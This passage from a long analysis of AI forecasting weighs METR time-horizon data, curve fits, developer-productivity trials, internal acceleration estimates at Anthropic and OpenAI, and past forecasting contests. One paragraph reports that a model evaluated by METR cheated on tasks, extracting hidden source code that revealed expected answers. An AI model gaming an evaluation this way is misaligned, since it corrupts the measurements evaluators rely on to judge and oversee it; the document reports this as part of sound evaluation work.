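An independent reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, supports the claim of fragility but not the claim about the inflection. It estimates each system's ability and each task's difficulty together, and lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. It tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line means that the horizon doubles at a steady rate.

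| Growth of ability | Parameters | Average date of a one-month horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | 3 | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | |

All four fit about equally well when the reanalysis scores them by leaving out one result at a time. That score is a weak test of the trend because a system's other results already show most of its ability. The dates differ much more for a horizon of 125 years, which the straight line reaches in July 2032 and the quadratic in December 2029.

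In the reanalysis, the power law could bend either way, and the fitted curve bends upwards, which suggests no slowdown. But the saturating curve, which levels off, fits no worse. Whether the record seems to rule out a slowdown therefore depends on which family of curves the analyst allows. The intervals are also too narrow, because the model treats the human times as exact.

The reanalysis also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. It distinguishes the horizon for tasks of typical difficulty for their length from the horizon for tasks picked at random, which may be unusually hard. For one recent system, probably Claude Opus 4.5, it gives an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. METR staff replied that their method is closer to the second definition, and a statistician who works with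 METR got longer 80% horizons than METR's. The dispute is mainly about the level of the horizons. Accepting the shorter horizons would delay the forecast dates by a year or two but barely change the growth rate, so the 80% horizon can still be used to test growth if every value comes from the same method.

### Putting the sigmoid on METR's current scale

Ge and colleagues fitted their curves to measurements from version 1.0 of METR's task suite, but METR measured the later systems on version 1.1. The sigmoid's ceiling therefore needs to be converted to the version 1.1 scale before it can be compared with a new result.

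The ceiling is twice the curve's value on 6 June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's old-suite horizons as 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. Since the sigmoid is typically off by only about 5 minutes, its value on 6 June should be roughly 100 minutes. The ceiling is then a little over three hours, and at most 3.7 hours if the curve's value lies between the two measurements.

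Two lines can link the old scale to the new one, one through all seven systems in METR's January table and one through the five most recent. Together they put the ceiling at 3.8 to 5.2 hours on version 1.1, with a middle value of about 4.5 hours.

METR put Claude Opus 4.5, another model from November 2025, at 289 minutes (4.8 hours) on the old suite, so this result needs no conversion. METR had published the figure before the paper appeared, but the fit did not include it. It is about half a doubling above the sigmoid's ceiling, well within the usual measurement error, so it doesn't refute the sigmoid. But it shows that a curve that typically misses the data it was fitted to by 5 minutes could miss a model from the same month by more than an hour.

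### What Claude Opus 4.6 could separate

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 182 days after GPT-5, and neither side's curve used its horizon. METR's January estimates give three versions of the exponential: a doubling every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, they predict

- 214 × 2^(182/196), or 6.8 hours
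- 214 × 2^(182/131), or 9.3 hours
- 214 × 2^(182/89), or 14.7 hours

METR measured a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. All three predictions lie well inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours that Lee reports. If GPT-5's horizon is treated as exact, that interval is consistent with any doubling time from about six weeks to just over a year. Starting instead from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the new suite, the same three rates predict only 6.9, 7.8 and 9.4 hours.

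The sigmoid's ceiling of 4.5 hours is just below METR's interval for Opus 4.6, but this is only modest evidence against the sigmoid. Neither side published a spread. If each forecast has the same total spread as A's and B's did, 1.07 doublings including METR's error, the Opus 4.6 measurement favours the 131-day exponential over the sigmoid by 2.3 to 1. METR's interval reaches 1.3 doublings below the estimate but 2.5 above it. The sigmoid is below the estimate, and using the smaller error on that side raises the ratio to about 4 to 1. The ratio gets close to 10 to 1 only if we treat both curves as exact.

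METR corrected its fitting program in March, and METR (2026) reports that the correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. This complicates the comparison slightly because the value for Opus 4.6 is corrected, but GPT-5's 214 minutes and the link between the suites are not. Lowering both forecasts by 20% would move the first ratio from 2.3:1 to 3:1.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The next result, in May, was higher but less precise. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes this as the upper edge of METR's range, where measurements are noisy. This comparison treats 16 hours as a lower bound.

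The table dates Mythos to early April, eight months after GPT-5, and uses the total spread of 1.07 doublings. The ratios show how far each exponential leads the single sigmoid. The last column gives two numbers, the first for a correlation of 0.5 between the two results' deviations and the second for independent deviations.

| Forecast | Opus 4.6, hours | Mythos, hours | Ratio from Opus 4.6 | Ratio from Mythos | Ratio from both |
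|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid, at its ceiling | 4.5 | 4.5 | | | |
| Doubling every 196 days | 6.8 | 8.4 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 4.6 to 7.9 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 9.3 | 12.9 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 8.9 to 20 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 14.7 | 23.7 | 2.3 | 16 | 14 to 37 |
| METR's result | 12.0 | 16 or more | | | |

The correlation matters because the same company built both models and METR tested both on the same tasks. If a decisive win requires odds of 10 to 1 under either assumption, only the 89-day exponential decisively beats the sigmoid. Even that result depends on the rough conversion of the ceiling. For Mythos alone, the 131-day exponential would lead by 6 to 1 with a ceiling of 5.2 hours and by about 15 to 1 with a ceiling of 3.8 hours.

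The comparison also depends on which exponential is used. Ge and colleagues were arguing against METR's original claim of a doubling every seven months, and the 196-day line is nearest to that claim. That line beats the sigmoid by less than 10 to 1. It also trails both faster exponentials, by 2 to 1 or more on the two results together. Crediting "the exponential" with the 89-day line's success would mean choosing the forecast after seeing the result.

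The claim that growth has passed its inflection can be tested without trusting the exact ceiling. If the inflection came in June 2025, the horizon should have gained fewer minutes per day afterwards. On version 1.1, the record rose from o3's 121 minutes to GPT-5's 214 in the 113 days around that date, a gain of 0.8 minutes a day. It then gained 2.8 minutes a day from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, and at least 3.1 from GPT-5 to Mythos.

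If the pace had stayed at 0.8, the horizon would be 6.1 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.9 hours for Mythos. The figure for Opus 4.6 is within METR's interval, so Opus 4.6 alone couldn't rule out an inflection in June 2025. But the figure for Mythos is less than half of METR's lower bound, which makes a June 2025 inflection hard to defend. The best case for levelling off is now a later inflection, which the two-part model already includes.

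### The two-part model after July

The measurements of Opus 4.6 and Mythos give almost no evidence about whether the two-part model is better than the 196-day exponential, because the two curves barely differ before July 2026. Both curves were too low for both systems, and both did slightly worse than the faster exponentials.

The next measurement came a week before the curves diverge, so it would have had the same weakness even if the model had not cheated. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The resulting horizon depends too heavily on how METR counts runs with cheating to test any of these curves.

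The plateau may be too high for version 1.1 to measure reliably. On 6 June 2026 the reasoning part of the two-part curve is at half its maximum and the base part has little growth left, so the predicted horizon can't rise much beyond double its June value. Doubling every 196 days from GPT-5's 138 minutes on the old suite gives 6.7 hours by that date. If the two-part curve was near that value, its ceiling would be around 13 hours on the old suite and, very roughly, 18 to 27 hours on version 1.1. METR considers version 1.1 measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so a true plateau would look much the same as a saturated test.

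Kinniment and colleagues published METR's longer tasks in November, which should remove that obstacle. According to Newsroom America, the update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, mainly on tasks whose results a program can check. The 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal relayed is weaker evidence against a plateau than it may seem, because a doubling time fitted over a long period responds slowly to a recent change. Suppose the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for two years and then stayed the same for four months. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced measurements on a logarithmic scale would still give a doubling time of 3.8 months.

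The horizons of systems released after 3 July are a much better test than the overall trend, but even they came too early to distinguish the forecasts well. METR's update appeared 140 days after the curves diverge on that date. If the two-part model had levelled off completely on 3 July, the 196-day exponential would have been only 0.7 doublings higher by the time of the update. With a spread of one doubling, the expected evidence is 1.3 to 1. If the exponential instead doubles every 3.6 months, the expected evidence is still only 2.3 to 1.

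An indirect estimate points more strongly against a plateau. Naam reproduces a chart in which Todd uses Anthropic's capability index to put the 80% horizon of the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours. That is more than three doublings above METR's 3.1 hours for early Mythos, and the two-part model allows about half as many. But the estimate assumes that the index and the horizon still move together, and Todd's earlier conversion of this kind put Mythos at about twice METR's figure. A measured horizon near 30 hours would be much stronger evidence against the model than one converted from the index. Naam rejects such extrapolations as a guide to real research work.

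### Curves that rise faster than an exponential

METR's estimated doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days for different periods could reflect either steady acceleration or a single change of pace. A single change would also produce shorter doubling times, because the later periods leave out more of the slow years. The reanalysis reports a visible kink in the record just before its main data begin, which is hard to fit with one smooth curve. To tell steady acceleration from a single change, an evaluator needs to measure the pace after the kink.

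The reported doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is slightly below the reanalysis's 95% interval for steady doubling, 3.7 to 5.1 months, which suggests acceleration. But it is longer than METR's 89 days for the period since 2024, which suggests slowing. Neither comparison deserves much weight, because the task suite changed in between and the reported figure is second-hand.

The best-known curve of this kind is the hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a fixed date:

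horizon = *A* / (*T* − *t*)

On a hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes four months, the next takes two and the one after that takes one, and the curve becomes infinite four months after that first doubling ends. According to Ge and colleagues, METR's original paper found that an exponential fitted the horizons substantially better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

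A hyperbola through GPT-5 and the central value for Opus 4.6 puts *T* at 23 April 2026. That forecast failed, since models were still failing tasks in November. But if the horizon of Opus 4.6 was really 5 hours, the low end of METR's interval, *T* moves to May 2027. Small measurement errors move the date so far that a missed date rules out one hyperbola but leaves many others possible. The reanalysis had the same problem when it fitted a curve with a date of infinite growth. Its estimate of that date hardly moved from its starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

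Milder acceleration takes longer to test. The quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027, and the steady exponential reaches it ten months later. At 4.3 months per doubling, the reanalysis's central estimate, the exponential would be 2.3 doublings behind in November 2027. That gap is just large enough for one measurement with a spread of one doubling to give expected evidence of 10 to 1. Allowing for the wide intervals around both dates would delay the test further. In 2026 the two curves are too close for measurements of Opus 4.6 or Mythos to provide much evidence for either.

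### What each side can still maintain

Someone who expects levelling off can no longer rely on the single sigmoid, but can keep the two-part model or an S-curve with a much higher ceiling, such as the reanalysis's saturating curve. The results up to Mythos show that a ceiling near 4.5 hours is probably too low, but not how high the ceiling must be.

Under the two-part model, Ge and colleagues expect a plateau unless another breakthrough produces gains as large as those from reasoning. In their view, METR's trend amounts to a prediction that such breakthroughs will keep coming. This disagreement is more interesting than the choice of curve, but if horizons keep rising, supporters of the two-part model can easily explain away the result by saying that a breakthrough must have happened.

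Their own formula, which compares models with and without reasoning, suggests a way to prevent that. The two sides could define a breakthrough as a new training method that multiplies the horizon by at least a factor agreed in advance when a developer adds it to an otherwise similar model. Each side would then give a probability that such a method will appear by the deadline. Companies seldom publish comparisons of similar models with and without a new method, so the arbiter might have to accept weaker evidence.

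Supporters of the exponential can say that, on tasks with checkable answers, growth continued until at least the spring of 2026 and was faster than METR originally estimated. They can't claim that the data rule out a slowdown after that. A later measurement could help decide between the exponential and the two-part model. If both sides agree on the horizon for June 2026, and the two-part model's ceiling is twice that value, the exponential has to rise 3.15 doublings above the June horizon before one measurement gives expected evidence of 10 to 1. This takes until February 2028 at one doubling every 196 days, or until May 2027 at one every 3.6 months. Both dates assume that METR can measure the new horizons as precisely as it measured Claude Opus 4.6's.

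## When tests and workplace measurements point different ways

The exponential and the S-curve both predict test results, but many forecasts are about work, where measurements can seem to contradict the tests. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, which suggests it would be useful to programmers. But when METR timed experienced programmers, they worked more slowly with it and similar models than without AI.

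### The trial of 2025

IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes the design of METR's study. METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. Each listed real tasks, from bug fixes to new features. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, so differences in skill between developers couldn't produce the result. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI.

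The developers expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and experts also forecast a speed-up, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards the developers still believed AI had made them 20% faster, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5.

Suppose a sceptic had predicted no change in working time while the developers predicted a 24% cut, each with a standard deviation of about 15%. With the trial's error included, the result favours the sceptic by about 19 to 1. That is decisive, even though he didn't predict the slowdown.

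The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people working on code they knew well. It is consistent with the one-hour horizon, because METR's human times are closer to what a newcomer would need. A repair that takes a newcomer an hour might take the person who wrote the code ten minutes, and explaining it to an AI system could take longer.

### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which used AI tools from late 2025. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

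The sample's makeup was a more serious problem than its size. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that some developers now depended on AI so much that they refused to work without it, so they couldn't take part in a trial that required them to. METR warned that the speed-up could be much higher for the missing developers and tasks.

For example, suppose AI saves half of all developers 40% of their time and saves the other half nothing, so the average saving is 20%. If three quarters of the first group refuse to take part, the trial will find an average saving of only 8%. That figure lies inside the new recruits' interval, while the true 20% lies outside it, because the interval accounts for chance differences in who takes part but not for a higher refusal rate among the developers AI helps most.

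Bowley adds that developers now work differently, which makes the time spent on a task a poor measure. Someone who supervises several AI agents at once may finish more tasks in a day even if each one takes longer. METR thought that developers had probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). The follow-up therefore can't show whether a forecast of a small gain or a large one was more accurate.

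Bowley doubts that a practical controlled experiment is still possible when everyone uses AI. One option is to randomly assign developers either this year's tools or last year's, since fewer would refuse this than would refuse to work without AI. Such a trial would measure how fast the benefit is growing, but not the total benefit.

The other option is to survey people. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. Asked the same question about each date, respondents said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Repeating the survey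 in 2027 would test whether respondents can predict their own answers, but someone would have to measure the work to test whether AI had made it 2.5 times as valuable.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

In autumn 2026 the main dispute was about how much AI speeds up AI research. METR ran an investigation inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published the results on 5 November. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

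They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and wrote that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them. That range is wider than the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the index-based estimate of 1.9. The interval mainly reflects how well trend lines fit the scores, while their range is a judgement that also allows for what the index may miss. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies by more than the interval when METR changes its method.

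Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

A slow starting period can make a company's later acceleration look much larger. Suppose leading companies normally gain 14 index points a year, and Anthropic gained 10 a year before October 2025 and 19 a year afterwards. Anthropic would then be improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast as the normal rate. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the frontier.

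Figures from OpenAI fit that explanation. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only 1.2 times that, and even this ratio may be too high, because OpenAI's models score better on the company's version of the index than on the original.

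In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, having seen the private data, thought Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. So at least some of the redacted evidence probably points to faster acceleration than the public report described.

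### Testing Greenblatt's forecast

Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. We can see how METR's study bears on his forecast by comparing that forecast with an invented rival that predicts a twofold speed-up with equal confidence. We assume that Greenblatt's range and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 each have an 80% chance of containing the true value.

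- On the index-based estimate of 1.9, with its published interval, the result favours the rival by about 32 to 1.
- On METR's overall judgement of about 2, with its wider range, the result favours the rival by only 3 to 1.

Both ratios come from the same investigation, but only the first decides between the forecasts. The narrower interval fits if the forecasts were about Anthropic's index, and the wider one if they were about how fast its models' abilities were growing.

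Greenblatt's range, as Zvi gives it, could also be a forecast of how much AI speeds up research. Testing it would then also depend on how much of Anthropic's 90% increase in pace was due to AI. If AI caused only a third of the increase, it sped up research by a factor of 1.3, the top of his range. If it caused 80%, METR's best guess, the factor would be about 1.7, which is above the range. The evidence for AI's share is largely redacted.

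The starting period matters here too. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. By that measure, even before METR's October 2025 dividing line, progress was already about 50% faster than its historical rate. A forecast of a 1.3-fold speed-up from the pace of 2025 therefore predicts much faster progress than one of 1.3 times the long-run pace.

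METR's figure of 1.9 uses Anthropic's index with newer models added. Anthropic's own earlier estimates, such as the figure of at least 1.5 times that Zvi cites from the Claude Opus 5.5 documentation, therefore don't independently confirm it.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, but thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Naam relays a reply from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who trace much of the speed-up to faster growth in spending and other inputs. They don't settle what share of it is due to AI.

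Growing inputs could produce a figure like METR's. If an index rises by the same number of points each time research effort doubles, a company that goes from doubling its effort every year to quadrupling it will improve twice as fast. It could add that effort through staff, data and computers for experiments, without increasing training compute.

The two explanations also overlap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, puts the median researcher's use of AI agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% from September. An economist would count this as spending on inputs, while METR would count it as help from AI, so "inputs explain most of it" and "AI explains most of it" could both be true. To test them against each other, the analyst has to count the cost of running agents separately.

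OpenAI measures how well its models predict held-out text, which mostly reflects pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, this measure improved much faster in 2026, and OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that the measure leaves out the later stages of training and that scores are hard to compare across companies because they split text into units differently. The measure also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly over those almost three years. So OpenAI's account neither confirms nor refutes METR's 80%.

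Staff surveys give much higher figures. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR called the Slack polls behind such figures very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. METR (2026) had earlier recommended that Anthropic's surveys use a larger sample, different framing and finer answer options. Redwood Research had also asked, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, what the survey question was and how long people had spent on it.

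Yet even a true twelvefold gain might only double the pace of progress. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes about half as long. The remaining 45% then takes up about nine tenths of the time, so speeding up the first part further would hardly help.

OpenAI put a better question to 101 research staff by asking what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, separately, 30% of its compute. If output is proportional to headcount, giving up 40% makes sense only if agents multiply output by at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The same calculation for compute gives about 1.4. Both figures still rest on opinions about an imaginary trade, but they are close to the result of METR's survey and far below 12.

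### What agents complete at work

Success rates on actual assignments depend less on people's impressions of their own productivity. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

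*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) had explained OpenAI's approach. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome, and this exclusion could raise or lower the success rate. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

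The main difficulty is that researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the agents improved. Suppose an agent does only monitoring and difficult coding, and its success rates stay at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grows from 10% to 39% of its tasks, its overall success rate rises from 30% to 46% even though the agent hasn't improved. OpenAI's September report shows a notable increase in monitoring between January and August. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work, which would make the agents' progress look slower than it was.

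An agent that fails more often than not can still save a lot of time. Suppose a job would take a researcher three hours. She gives it to an agent, spends half an hour on instructions and checks, and does the job herself if the agent fails. At the March success rate of 23%, she needs 2.8 hours on average. At October's 46%, she needs 2.1 hours, which makes her 1.4 times as fast as without AI. But even at October's rate, she loses time if the instructions and checks take longer than about an hour and 20 minutes. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take considerable effort to correct, and similar corrections might explain the slowdown in the 2025 trial.

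### Naam's gap between benchmarks and work

Naam uses the same kind of data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published its chart with the release of its Gemini Argon model. He then converts capability-index scores into METR-style 80% horizons, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure (about nine hours) and 41 times as long as Google's (about six hours).

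There are good reasons to expect a gap. METR admits, in a list that Witkin quotes, that few of its tasks require careful use of a limited resource. Lee points out that workplace tasks connect to other tasks, that goals may change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the job was done well. But the size of Naam's gap depends on three conversions.

The nine-hour and six-hour figures are predictions from an index, not measured horizons. Replacing them with the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for an early version of Mythos shrinks the gaps to 12-fold for OpenAI and 21-fold for Google. This comparison understates the gaps, since the companies' autumn models should be better than a model from the spring.

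Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast as the skilled newcomers on whom METR bases its task lengths. If OpenAI's and Google's times are for their own specialists, up to a factor of ten in the gaps comes from timing different kinds of workers. Correcting for the full factor of ten would leave gaps of 3.3 and 4.1 times, so Naam is right that the correction doesn't close the gap, but it would remove most of it.

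Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. An 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to such requests, although Naam says that uncertainty about his correction doesn't change his conclusions much. If 10% of requests are bound to fail, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which cuts the horizon by more than half at METR's usual slope. If 15% are bound to fail, the horizon falls to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and at 20% even a perfect agent could not do better than 80%.

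Benchmark horizons probably overstate the length of assignment that a company can safely hand over, but these conversions leave the size of the gap very uncertain. If specialists are the full ten times as fast, the remaining gap at OpenAI is 3.3-fold, and it would disappear if Naam's correction had missed a further 13% of hopeless requests. If specialists are only twice as fast and his correction is right, the gap is still 16-fold.

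Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The choice of 80% matters here. OpenAI's published success rates for March and October are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation, with each range of task lengths represented by its midpoint on the scale of doublings:

| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
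|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The figures in the 80% row are extrapolated far below two hours, so they are much less certain than those in the 50% row, although October's 16 minutes happens to match Naam's adjusted figure. The 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's trend. Someone who forecast that benchmark growth would carry over to work could cite the 50% row, and Naam could cite the 80% row. Both would be right about the measure they cited, because agents got much better at long tasks while their reliability on short ones improved far less.

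A constant share of hopeless requests can't explain the slow growth at 80%, because it would shorten the horizon by the same factor in both months. A growing share could, if researchers started giving agents vaguer work. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the share grew.

### Tests with open-ended tasks

A test can include messy work without letting users choose the tasks. METR's November update moved towards this by including tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. Changes in what users delegate can't explain this result, which supports Naam's view that success on checkable tasks doesn't guarantee good judgement. But the result depends partly on the graders' standards, and designing evaluations is only one kind of research. Suppose one forecaster had given a 60% chance that AI would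 design useful evaluations by November, and a rival had given 20%. The failure would favour the rival by 2 to 1, but this is a modest shift and doesn't show whether AI judgement is improving quickly or slowly.

METR has also tried an open-ended task with a numerical score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, AI is cheaper. The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps.

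METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent contest record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR used interviews and an AI model's estimates to work out that a 1% gain would take a person about 16 hours, or $2,500. The models' expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

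This result is evidence against the expectation that these models would replace researchers. It is weaker evidence against Anthropic's acceleration, which METR attributed mainly to AI assisting people, because the agents worked alone. They also started from code that volunteers had already improved many times, so few easy gains remained.

### Data that would separate the explanations

These measurements test different forecasts, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would be a mistake. The table lists the forecast each measurement can test and the additional data that would best resolve its ambiguity.

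| Measurement | Forecast it can test | Most useful further data |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate for Anthropic | How fast one company's models improve on checkable tasks | The same index for rivals' internal models over the same months |
| The 80% share attributed to AI | How much AI speeds up AI research | The progress of similar teams with and without the newest agents, assigned at random |
| Staff surveys | How useful researchers think AI is | Timed samples of the same people's work |
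| OpenAI's success rates | What agents complete at OpenAI | March's tasks, repeated with October's agents |
| Google's chart | What agents complete at Google | A second period, measured in the same way |
| Naam's ratios | Whether benchmark task lengths carry over to work | Researchers' own times and failure rates on a sample of the same requests |
| METR's judgement tasks | Whether AI can do research that no program can mark | Later models on the same tasks, with graders who don't know which model did the work |
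| The expenditure horizon | Whether AI research is cheaper than human research | Less heavily optimised projects, and people working with agents |

Randomly assigning agents to teams would be the most informative of these, because it would measure AI's effect directly instead of inferring it from what other causes don't explain. A company could withhold only its newest agents, from some teams, for a few months. It would have to accept slower research in those teams, and OpenAI's survey suggests that the researchers would rather lose 40% of their colleagues than lose the agents.

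## How well-known forecasters have fared against later results

Most forecasters with a public record have predicted benchmark scores rather than what AI achieves at work. In 2021 and 2022 nearly everyone underestimated progress, but in 2025 a famous scenario overestimated it. In November 2026 the people behind that scenario decided that their newer, more cautious forecasts had underestimated the pace of progress.

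### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave predictive distributions for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 and competed for $5,000 per benchmark. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

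| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |

The MATH and MMLU results were far into the upper tails of the forecasts. The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, three years later than they did.

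The forecasters' errors may have come partly from the website, which limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result without this limit. He was 90% sure that his MATH forecast would still have missed. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose software had no such limit. Samotsvety thought there was only about a 25% chance that the top MATH score would pass 50.3% by 2026.

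Google's Minerva model raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50.3% on the day of the forecast deadline. If its result had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. The MMLU result is therefore better evidence that the forecasters underestimated progress.

Steinhardt added his own forecasts for the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that MATH had reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and that the MMLU result was at his 66th. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. The MATH result fell within the range given by Hypermind's forecasters, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the experts and then the superforecasters from a 2022 tournament, and Hypermind last.

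Steinhardt placed the tournament's two groups in the middle of that ranking based on how well their forecasts agreed with a newer one from Metaculus, not on results, because the tournament had asked about 2024 instead of 2023. The two benchmarks were also nearly one piece of evidence, because GPT-4 set the MMLU record and a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 set the MATH record. One participant skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

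The results also depended on which tools the rules allowed. In August 2023, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with a tool for running code, already above the 80% that the tournament's median expert expected for 2024. That score did not count because Steinhardt's contest barred calculators.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

For that tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants tried to persuade one another and could revise their answers. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

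| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
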